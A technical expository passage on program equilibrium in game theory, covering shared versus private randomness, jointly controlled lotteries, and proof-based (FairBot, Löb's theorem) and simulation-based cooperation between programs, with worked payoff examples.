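Tennenholtz's theorem covers only the payoffs in that set that independent mixed strategies can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes clear that this limit applies when the programs have no shared source of randomness.

The programs' actions are independent because each program flips its own coins. Once the players have submitted their programs, each program's text and input determine the probabilities of its actions. Each program can read the other's text but can't see how the other's coins will land, so the probability of any pair of actions is the product of two separate probabilities, just as it is when people randomize in different rooms. Tennenholtz points out that the theorem doesn't average over different programs, and leaves mixtures of programs for later work.

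A game from Kalai and colleagues shows the loss this causes. Two people want the same indivisible thing, and each can insist on having it or yield. If exactly one insists, that person gets it; otherwise, neither does.

| Insist-or-yield | Other insists | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Yield** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

A public coin flip solves the problem fairly. On heads the first player insists and the second yields, and on tails they swap. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so neither player gains by disobeying the coin, and each gets 2.5 on average.

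Now suppose that the programs have only private coins. Let the first player insist with probability x and the second with probability y. The first is the only one to insist with probability x(1 − y), and the second with probability (1 − x)y. The players' payoffs are equal only if these two probabilities are equal, which means that x = y. Each then gets

3x(1 − x) + 2(1 − x)x = 5x(1 − x),

and this is never more than 1.25, its value at x = 1/2. Half the time the players either both insist or both yield, and the item goes to waste. The minimax value is 1.2, so 1.25 each is a program equilibrium. It is a tiny improvement on the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives each player 1.2, and it is half of what the public coin achieves. The programs could also simply agree that the first player will insist, but then the payoffs are 3 and 2.

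This loss is easy to overlook because it does not show up in Chicken. Two drivers who swerve independently with probability 0.79 get 5.25 each, the same as in the best symmetric correlated equilibrium. They crash about 4 percent of the time, which a mediator would prevent, but they make up for it because both swerve more often than they would with the mediator. In Chicken, players with private coins can reach all the payoffs that a mediator can produce, although usually with a different distribution over outcomes.

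In other games, programs with private coins beat the mediator and still fall well short of what is possible. Kalai and colleagues call one of them fight-or-relinquish:

| Fight-or-relinquish | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting strictly dominates relinquishing, so both players fight in every Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium, and each gets 2. A public coin doesn't help a mediator here, because the player told to relinquish would fight and get 2 instead of 0.

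Programs can threaten to fight anyone whose text doesn't match, which holds a deviator to 2. Any agreement that gives each player at least 2 is therefore stable. If each program fights with probability x and relinquishes otherwise, each player's payoff is

2x² + 10x(1 − x) = 10x − 8x².

This is highest at x = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. The players would get 5 each if a fair coin chose exactly one of them to fight each time, but private coins can't coordinate their choices.

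### Random numbers inside the programs

The simplest remedy is a random signal that all the programs can read. Cooper and colleagues prove that with this signal, programs can reach every payoff that correlated play can produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax value. Unlike players who see a mediator's public coin, these players cannot reconsider after the toss. In fight-or-relinquish, the loser has already submitted a program that relinquishes on that result.

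If there is no shared signal, the players can create one. Each player picks a random number and writes it into their program's text. Once both programs are submitted, they combine the two numbers and use the result to choose their actions. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. Two drivers could run one by each announcing 0 or 1 at the same moment.

In Kalai and colleagues' proof of their folk theorem, each player submits a device with three parts: a proposed distribution over joint actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices propose the same distribution, they add their numbers modulo one, which means they drop the whole part of the sum. The distribution divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each pair of actions, each as long as that pair's probability. The devices play the pair whose segment contains the result. If the proposals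 differ, each device plays its fallback action.

In fight-or-relinquish, the players can agree that the first fights alone if the result is below 1/2 and the second fights alone otherwise. Suppose the first submits 0.7 and the second 0.6. The sum is 1.3, so the result is its fractional part, 0.3, and the first player fights. The second could have been the one to fight by submitting 0.9, which would have made the result 0.6, but had to choose without knowing the first player's number.

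Neither player can change the odds of the lottery if the other picks a number at random. If the interval from 0 to 1 is bent into a circle, adding 0.9 to a point moves it nine-tenths of the way around. When the first player's number is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, it is still equally likely to be anywhere after a rotation. The second player chooses only the size of the rotation, so every number they might submit gives the same 50 percent chance of winning. The same argument applies with the players swapped.

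A player who proposes a different distribution or opts out triggers the fallback actions. In equilibrium, each player has drawn their fallback from the mixed strategy that limits the other to their minimax value. The deviator therefore gains nothing if the agreed plan gives them at least that value.

The opponent's device must not be able to respond to the fallback. Kalai and colleagues show why with a variant of fight-or-relinquish that has two styles of fighting. When both players fight, the first gets 3 and the second 1 if their styles differ, and the reverse if their styles match. To hold an opponent to an average of 2, a player has to choose a style at random. If the opponent's device could respond to the chosen style, the opponent would get 3.

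The folk theorem that follows covers every finite two-player game. For each game, a single collection of devices has equilibria that produce all the individually rational correlated outcomes, the last set in the chain. Commitment is voluntary, since players can still play the base game without committing to anything. The table compares the highest payoff that both players can get at the same time under each arrangement.

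| Best equal payoff to each player | Nash | Correlated | Programs with private coins | Programs with a joint lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insist-or-yield** | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| **Fight-or-relinquish** | 2 | 2 | 3.125 | 5 |
| **Chicken** | 4.67 | 5.25 | 6 | 6 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The collection of devices is infinite because the random number can take any value between 0 and 1. A finite collection is enough if all the probabilities in the plan are multiples of 1/n for some fixed n, which is precise enough for most uses. For games whose payoffs are rational numbers, Kalai and colleagues show that a finite collection can reach every individually rational payoff exactly only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In fight-or-relinquish, these payoffs form a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2), so a finite collection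 can only approximate the full set.

For insist-or-yield, two numbers are enough, as in the drivers' coin toss. Each player signs a contract and seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. Under the contract, the first player insists if the numbers match, and the second insists if they don't. Instead of using envelopes, each player can openly submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract compares how many prime factors the two numbers have. In practice, only the player who created a number can tell how many prime factors it has until that player reveals them.

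### Lotteries between ordinary programs

Kalai and colleagues' devices are mathematical objects designed for the proof. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, gets a similar result with ordinary computer programs, including programs that may run forever. Fortnow discounts payoffs for running time instead of forbidding loops. If a program takes t steps, its player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps reduce a player's payoff by about a tenth of a percent. If a program never produces an action, its player gets nothing, and the opponent gets the best payoff that the opponent's own action allows, discounted for time.

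Each player writes a random string of n bits into an otherwise fixed program. If the other program fits the agreed template, the two programs combine their strings by XOR, which gives 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 01 XOR 11 is 10. The programs then look up the result in a table of joint actions.

With two bits there are four possible results. In fight-or-relinquish, suppose the table has the first player fight alone on three of them and the second fight alone on 00. The average payoffs are 7.5 and 2.5. The second player would gain if 00 came up more often, but can't make that happen by choosing a particular string. If the second player always submits 11, the first player's four equally likely strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, turn into 11, 10, 01 and 00, so each result still comes up a quarter of the time. The same is true of any other fixed string. The running time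 doesn't depend on the string, so a player also can't gain by choosing one that is faster to process.

The second player might try to cheat by submitting a program that reads the first player's string and works out which string would win. That program doesn't fit the template, so the first player's program punishes it by simulating it and choosing the reply to its output that hurts the second player most. If the second player's program tries to simulate the first player's program in return, neither ever finishes, and the second player gets zero.

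This threat is harsher than the ordinary one because the deviator can't use randomness to conceal its action. Fortnow's programs are deterministic, so even if a player picks a program at random, the opponent can find out what that program will do. In the variant with two fighting styles, the opponent can find out the deviator's style, which lowers the most a deviator can get from 2 to 1. Fortnow's folk theorem therefore covers some outcomes that give a player less than the minimax value.

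The theorem has a condition of its own. Each player must be able to get more, in at least one outcome of the game, than the punishment would leave them, or there is nothing to pay for the computing time. Fortnow gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise:

| Fortnow's example | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players want average payoffs of 1 and 3, which they could get by tossing a coin between "up, left" and "down, right". The row player can never get more than 1, and always gets 1 by going up. Reading the other program and looking up the result takes time, so the row player would rather submit a program that goes up at once. The only programs worth submitting for the row player are therefore ones that act without reading the other program. But if the row player sometimes goes up and never reads the column player's program,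 the column player does best to go left every time, so "down, right" is never played. No program equilibrium gives payoffs close to 1 and 3.

When the condition holds, the equilibrium payoffs can be as close as desired to those of the agreed plan, if δ is close enough to 1. An exact match isn't always possible, because the probabilities have to be multiples of 1/2ⁿ and the programs take time to run.

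Fortnow also applies the idea to a game with no Nash equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 100. If they name the same number, each gets 50. However one player chooses a number, even at random, the other can do better by naming a large enough number, so no pair of strategies is stable. Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium here because there are infinitely many actions. Fortnow's programs both name 1 when they recognize each other. Against any other program, they work out its number and name the next one up. A player who switches to another program therefore gets nothing, while players who both keep Fortnow's programs get almost 50 each.

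### Punishing one player among three

Combining random numbers in this way closes the gap between programs and mediators in two-player games. With three or more players, there is a second gap, because it matters whether the punishers can coordinate.

In an example game, a thief must leave a building by one of two doors, and two guards each choose a door to watch. The guards catch the thief only if both watch the door the thief uses. The thief gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and each guard gets 1 if the thief is caught and 0 otherwise.

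If the guards watch the left door with independent probabilities x and y, they have probability xy of catching a thief who goes left and (1 − x)(1 − y) of catching one who goes right. The product of these probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. A thief who picks the safer door therefore escapes at least three-quarters of the time. But if the guards toss one coin to choose a door and both go there, the thief escapes only half the time.

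A mediator can bring about that second result in a correlated equilibrium by sending both guards to the same random door and the thief to an independently chosen one. The thief has no reason to disobey, because the thief's recommendation reveals nothing about where the guards are. The guards have no reason to disobey either, because a guard who goes to a different door from the other guard never makes a catch. The thief's payoff is 1/2. Programs with private coins can't reach this outcome, because the punishers in Tennenholtz's theorem randomize independently, so every program equilibrium must give the thief at least 3/4.

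A random signal that everyone can read doesn't help the guards, because the thief's program could read it too and use the other door. So Cooper and colleagues keep the minimax value for independent punishers even when they allow shared randomness. The guards need a random signal hidden from the thief. Kalai and colleagues say that their method extends to any number of players if the punishers control the punishment jointly, using random numbers in their own devices. As in the two-player case, the thief's device must not be able to react to those numbers.

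### Programs can also make things worse

The folk theorems describe everything that programs can sustain, including outcomes that nobody would want. In Chicken, suppose each driver submits a program that swerves with probability 0.24 if the other driver's program has identical text, and goes straight otherwise. The drivers crash more than half the time, and each gets an average of about 2. The worst symmetric correlated equilibrium gives each driver 3.6, so both do worse than under any symmetric plan a mediator could sustain.

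Neither driver can gain by switching programs. If the other program kept swerving with probability 0.24, a driver who always swerved would get nearly 3. But the other program would detect the changed text and go straight, leaving the driver with 2. The same threat sustains both the good outcome and this one.

Program equilibria can also be very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's program could always cooperate with the agreed partner program, which cooperates only a third of the time. The first player then gets 1 on average and the second gets 4.33. This is still an equilibrium because the first player would get no more than 1 by deviating. The theorems don't predict which of these equilibria players will choose.

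### When there is nothing to gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The minimax theorem implies that the payoffs the two players can guarantee themselves also add up to zero. If programs gave one player more than their guarantee, the other would get less than theirs, and would do better to submit a program that plays their safest strategy. Each player's payoff is therefore the same as in ordinary play, although the programs might reach it differently, for example by tossing a coin to choose between "rock against paper" and "paper against rock".

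This argument requires that players can randomize without revealing the result, which they can't do in Fortnow's model. Fortnow requires nonnegative payoffs, so let a win in rock-paper-scissors be worth 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. A player who breaks the agreement has to submit a program with a definite move, and the other program finds that move and beats it, so the deviator gets 0. By the argument of Fortnow's proof, even a lopsided agreement that gives the players close to 1.9 and 0.1 is therefore stable. The game is still zero-sum in the sense that the payoffs have a fixed total, but programs change how the players divide it.

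Programs can also add nothing in games where the players' interests partly agree. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg asked in 2026 when a game has only one individually rational correlated outcome. In such a game, programs add no new outcomes, because the other three sets in the chain are never empty and lie inside the set of individually rational correlated outcomes, so all four sets contain only that outcome.

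The answer involves what they call enforcement games. Such a game has a special combination of actions, a*, with these properties:

- every player gets 0 at a*;
- each player i can guarantee at least 0 by playing their part, aᵢ*, whatever the others do;
- at every other combination of actions, the players' payoffs add up to less than 0.

They prove that a game has a unique individually rational correlated outcome exactly when rescaling its payoffs can turn it into an enforcement game. Rescaling means multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant, both of which may differ between players. This doesn't change any player's preferences between lotteries.

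One direction of the proof is short. If a distribution over joint actions gives some probability to combinations other than a*, its expected total is negative, because those combinations have negative totals and a* has a total of 0. At least one player must therefore expect less than 0. That player could have guaranteed 0 by playing their part in a*, so the distribution isn't individually rational, and only a* is left. The other direction is harder and uses the solution of an auxiliary zero-sum game to find the right multipliers.

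Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's main example is about parking, and a version with a single parking place is a two-by-two game. Two drivers each decide whether to pay. Parking is worth 10 and costs 2, and the fine for not paying is 5. An inspector always catches drivers who haven't paid but has time to fine only one, chosen at random if neither paid.

| Parking | Other pays | Other doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
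| **Pay** | 8, 8 | 8, 5 |
| **Don't pay** | 5, 8 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Subtracting 8 from every payoff turns this into an enforcement game:

| Parking, rescaled | Other pays | Other doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **Don't pay** | −3, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A driver who pays gets 0 whatever the other does. The drivers' payoffs total −3 if only one pays and −1 if neither does. If two programs agreed that neither driver would pay, each driver would expect −0.5 but could get 0 by paying. No threat can prevent this, because the other driver can't lower the payoff of someone who has paid.

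Paying is dominant in this small game, but programs can help even when an action is dominant. Defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and programs help there because mutual cooperation has a higher total payoff than mutual defection. Programs can also add nothing when paying isn't dominant, as in Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's original game. That game has at least three parking places along a loop, and the inspector starts at a random one and fines the first offender found. With three places and the same numbers, a driver who parks just behind another offender in the inspector's path is fined only a third of the time. That driver expects 10 − 5/3, or about 8.33, which is better than the 8 from paying. But two offenders together face a fine of 5, more than the 4 they save by not paying, so at least one of them expects less than 8. That driver would rather pay, so both drivers paying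 is still the only individually rational outcome.

If a game has only one individually rational outcome, that outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each player would strictly lose by deviating. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also show that in every other game, apart from exceptions that a small change in the payoffs would remove, the set of individually rational correlated outcomes is strictly larger than the set of lotteries over Nash equilibria. In almost all of these other two-player games, programs with a joint lottery can therefore produce a distribution of actions that players can't reach by using a public coin to choose among Nash equilibria. The new distribution doesn't always change the payoffs, though, as zero-sum games show.

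Even in a game with plenty to gain, programs need enough information about each other to achieve those gains. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, any information that program might receive and any action, the player could substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.

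Suppose two programs produce an outcome in which the first player would gain by changing actions. The first player can then submit a substitute that looks the same but takes the better action. The second player's program receives the same information, so it acts as before, and the first player gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperating programs are therefore stable only if a program that defects would look different. Testing a program on a few sample opponents may not reveal the difference, because the program could cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

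## Do the programs have to be identical copies?

The identical-copy program cooperates only if the other program's text matches its own character for character. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that a small difference is enough to break the match. One programmer might leave an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both players meant to cooperate, yet each gets 1 instead of 3. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but people who write long programs independently can't rely on matching.

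A player could give its program a list of other acceptable texts. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that someone would have to write the list in advance, and that the program would still defect against any program not on it. A looser check, such as searching for a particular phrase, is no better, because a rival can include the phrase and defect anyway.

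Alternatively, a program can respond to the other program's behavior rather than its code. It can try to prove what the other will do, or run the other and see. Researchers call the resulting equilibria robust, although Oesterheld told Filan that the idea is intuitive and has no formal definition. Nobody has specified exactly which changes to a program should be harmless.

### Cooperating on proof

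Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Such a proof is easy to find if the other program always cooperates. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot cannot find one for a program that defects against it, such as one that always defects, so it defects too.

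Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see. Each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both searches must fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, around 95 percent guessed that the programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

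Löb's theorem is about formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write □P for "the system has a proof of P". The theorem says that if the system can prove

□P → P,

then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because □P → P looks harmless. It says only that if P has a proof, then P is true, and one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove that about every statement. But if the system could prove it about "1 = 2", then by Löb's theorem it could prove that 1 = 2. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a system able to prove its own consistency must be inconsistent.

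For most statements, then, □P → P is not available for free. It is available for statements about FairBots, because a proof that they will cooperate makes them cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The two programs may have different texts. Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
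2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, which means that □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Proofs of A and of B therefore exist, so both programs find the one they need and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found this result, in an unpublished draft. The programs can have different source code and be written in different languages. They can even search in different proof systems if these have enough in common.

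The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the apparent regress of endless proofs about proofs by using a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate." Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one, and by combining the two it can prove that the programs cooperate. The programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument therefore proves Ψ, and because Ψ has a proof, the programs do cooperate.

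The same reasoning can produce defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Although this program sounds more generous than FairBot, two copies of it defect against each other, because a proof that they will defect would make them do so. The descriptions of FairBot and this program are each consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the outcome depends on which action a proof triggers.

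Two FairBots are in equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects gets at most 1, because FairBot will find no proof of cooperation, and a player whose program cooperates gets at most 3. Against a program that always cooperates, however, FairBot gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

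PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its extra check. To prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, it has to show that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so PrudentBot makes this check with an added axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

### Limiting the length of the proof

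FairBot can't be implemented as described, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof, and an unlimited search might never end. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, has the program search only for proofs of at most k characters and defect if it finds none. If k is too small, two such programs defect against each other, because even simple facts about programs take some space to prove.

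To show that they cooperate when k is large, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be the statement that two programs with limit k cooperate. Suppose the system can prove, for all large k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system has a single proof, of fixed length, that p(k) is true for all large k. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only the characters needed to write out k, and their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. For large enough k, the whole proof therefore fits within the limit.

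The programs don't need the same text or the same limit on proof length. Critch showed that any two programs will cooperate if each does so on finding a sufficiently short proof that the other will. Cooperation doesn't require certainty either. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other does so with probability at least q. Two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

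Duclaux and colleagues formalized this theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Critch had assumed that the system can verify one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough. This part takes up about 96,000 of the formalization's 159,000 lines. Language-model agents wrote most of the code, which doesn't affect its reliability because Lean checks the result.

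They also settled what happens when FairBot with a length limit plays its mirror image, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. This FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, while the mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that they must take opposite actions. Critch and colleagues doubted this argument because the swap doesn't apply inside the proof checker, which might treat the two words differently.

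Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system in which it does. Their axioms specify that one action stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the actions throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together and the programs take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every limit k it defects and its mirror image cooperates. With these payoffs, the mirror image, which cooperates by default, gets 0 and FairBot gets 5.

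Circular reasoning of this kind is easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. If the program found a proof of the quoted statement, it would defect, and the statement would be true because its "if" part would be false. Since a proof would make the statement true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists.

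It is still partly unresolved whether two PrudentBots cooperate when their proof searches have length limits. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs that search for proofs up to a suitable length. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues study, both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit k, so it may have to prove within k symbols that another search of length k fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be. If one exists, two of these PrudentBots cooperate when k is large; otherwise, they defect.

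### Cooperating by simulation

A program can avoid logic by running the other program and copying its action, but two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, regardless of what the other program does. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. This resembles tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

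When two of these grounded programs meet, each simulation either stops, with probability ε, or starts one more. The probability of reaching at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the process ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1, the average is 9 and the chance of 50 or more is about 0.5 percent. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that action, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate every time, whatever the value of ε.

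ε does matter when a rival tries to take advantage. Suppose the rival's program cooperates with probability q. The grounded program then cooperates with probability

r = ε + (1 − ε)q.

The rival's real action and its simulated action come from separate coin flips, so they are independent. When the rival cooperates, it gets 3r on average. When it defects, it gets 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r. Its expected payoff is therefore

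3qr + (1 − q)(1 + 4r) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

At q = 1 this equals 3. At q = 0 it equals 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε is above 1/2. But always defecting is not the most profitable deviation. The expression peaks at

q = (3 − 5ε) / (2 − 2ε),

which is at least 1 only if ε ≤ 1/3. With ε = 0.4, for instance, a rival that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02. Two grounded programs are therefore in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3.

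The limit on ε also depends on the reward for defecting alone. If that reward is T instead of 5, with T at least 4, the condition becomes ε ≤ (6 − T)/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses T = 4, which allows ε up to 2/3. If T is 6 or more, no positive ε works, because the rival gains by defecting occasionally. The identical-copy program and FairBot have no such limit, since neither cooperates with a program that sometimes defects.

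### Do the different programs cooperate with one another?

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other, so players don't have to agree on a method in advance. Suppose FairBot meets a grounded program. If there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The grounded program then certainly cooperates too, either at once or by copying FairBot. So if there is a proof that the grounded program cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

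PrudentBot needs a small change, because a grounded program sometimes cooperates even with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot can instead require a proof that the other program would defect against such a defector with at least some threshold probability, set no higher than 1 − ε. The table gives the average payoff to the program in each row, with ε = 0.1 and no limit on proof length.

| Payoff to the row program | Identical-copy | FairBot | PrudentBot | Grounded | Always cooperate | Always defect |
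|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical-copy** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Grounded** | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

FairBot, PrudentBot and the grounded program cooperate in every pairing, and each pairing is an equilibrium. The identical-copy program cooperates with none of them, so a player who expects a cooperative rival but doesn't know the rival's method should avoid it. The grounded program is simple, but it gets a slightly lower payoff against defectors.

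### Why simulation is harder with three players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to simulate both of the others. Cooper and colleagues show that this usually fails to finish. Each program starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of simulations is multiplied by 2(1 − ε) at each level. When ε is below 1/2, this factor is greater than 1, and the probability that the simulations ever end is ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 for ε = 0.1.

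Simulating one randomly chosen player keeps the process finite, and it works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where any player can punish any other by defecting. It fails when the punisher must know who defected. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from either of them and give it to the other.

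If nobody defects and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 or 3 defects, that player gains 5. The other can defect in response, but that takes away only 3, so player 1 has to take away another 3 to make defecting unprofitable. But suppose player 1's program simulates player 2, and player 2 defects. Player 2 may have started it, or may have been punishing player 3 for a defection in a simulation further down, so player 1's program can't determine which of them to punish.

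In Cooper and colleagues' remedy, each program first computes its "time step" in an imaginary repeated game. All the programs read the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and a program's time step is the count of numbers before the first one below ε. With ε = 0.1 and a sequence that begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the time step is 2. A program on step 0 acts immediately. A program on a later step simulates all the players on every earlier step, then chooses its action based on that simulated history.

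The simulator puts a simulated program on an earlier step by deleting numbers from the start of the sequence. In the example, a program that receives 0.35, 0.04 is on step 1, and one that receives only 0.04 is on step 0. Every simulation is on an earlier step than the program that runs it, so the process must end. The simulated programs can't detect the simulation, because a shortened sequence looks like any other. Player 1's program can now identify who defected first and punish that player.

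Many of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs can't reuse results, their expected running time is infinite when ε is small, even though they finish with probability 1. If each program stores its results, only one simulation per player is needed on each step, and the expected running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε.

A rival might try to escape detection by acting on private coin flips that the simulations don't share. The programs therefore flag any simulated program that reads its private coins, and can punish it. With these safeguards, simulation alone is enough for Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem for programs with shared randomness, so the programs never have to compare texts.

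### What simulation misses without a shared signal

If the programs have only private coins, the same approach still works in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The example with players 2 and 3 is such a game, and all three players cooperate in equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. In other games, occasional defection becomes a problem because simulating a program on one set of coin flips doesn't show what it will do on another.

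Running more simulations sometimes solves this. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either is fair and returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program sends the money only if player 2's program is fair in a simulation. A player 2 who keeps everything a quarter of the time then averages $2.25, more than the $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same player 2 averages only about $1.69, and player 2 earns the most by always being fair.

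But there are games in which no simulation-based program succeeds. In another of their examples, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold and get 10 each if all cooperate. A defector takes 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, although only the first two defectors in numerical order get any gold. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. Tennenholtz's programs sustain full cooperation because, if the text of one pirate's program differs, the other two programs each hire a lawyer and that pirate gets 9 instead of 10.

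Now suppose the pirates' programs can only simulate one another, and pirate 1 submits a program that defects three times in four. Each of the other two programs' simulations shows defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other's and of what pirate 1 really does. If each program responds to a simulated defection by hiring a lawyer, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If each responds by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Against the time-step programs, extra simulations don't help, because pirate 1's program can base its choice on a random number that is the same in all of one opponent's simulations.

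Cooper and colleagues extend the result to all simulation-based programs that don't punish others by running forever. Each such program has its own time step, the depth of its simulations, and can detect only defections on earlier steps. A pirate can therefore choose to defect only on late steps. To deter this, pirates 1 and 2 would usually each have to be on a later step than the other, which is impossible. So private simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs reach by comparing texts. Exactly which outcomes it can reach is an open question.

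### What proof and simulation cost

The simplest way to look for a proof is to go through every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the proof's length. Critch and colleagues note that the search order doesn't affect the theorem. If two programs start their search with the known proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. But a prepared proof helps less when the programs can differ more from what their programmers expected. Duclaux and colleagues found the outcomes of their matches by proving theorems about the programs, because running the searches would be impractical.

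Proof also requires a program that others can analyze. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. FairBot would then defect even against a neural network that was certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this because it rewards players for submitting programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. But two players who want to cooperate still get only 1 each if their programs are opaque.

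A simulator only has to run the other program, so it works even if that program is opaque. But it may have to run the program many times, and it sometimes cooperates with defectors. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers an unconditional defector's payoff from 1.4 to 1.04, but raises the average number of simulations between two grounded programs from 9 to 99. If each run of a large model takes a lot of compute, the players may have to use a larger ε and lose more to defectors.

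## Has the benchmark been beaten, or has the game been changed?

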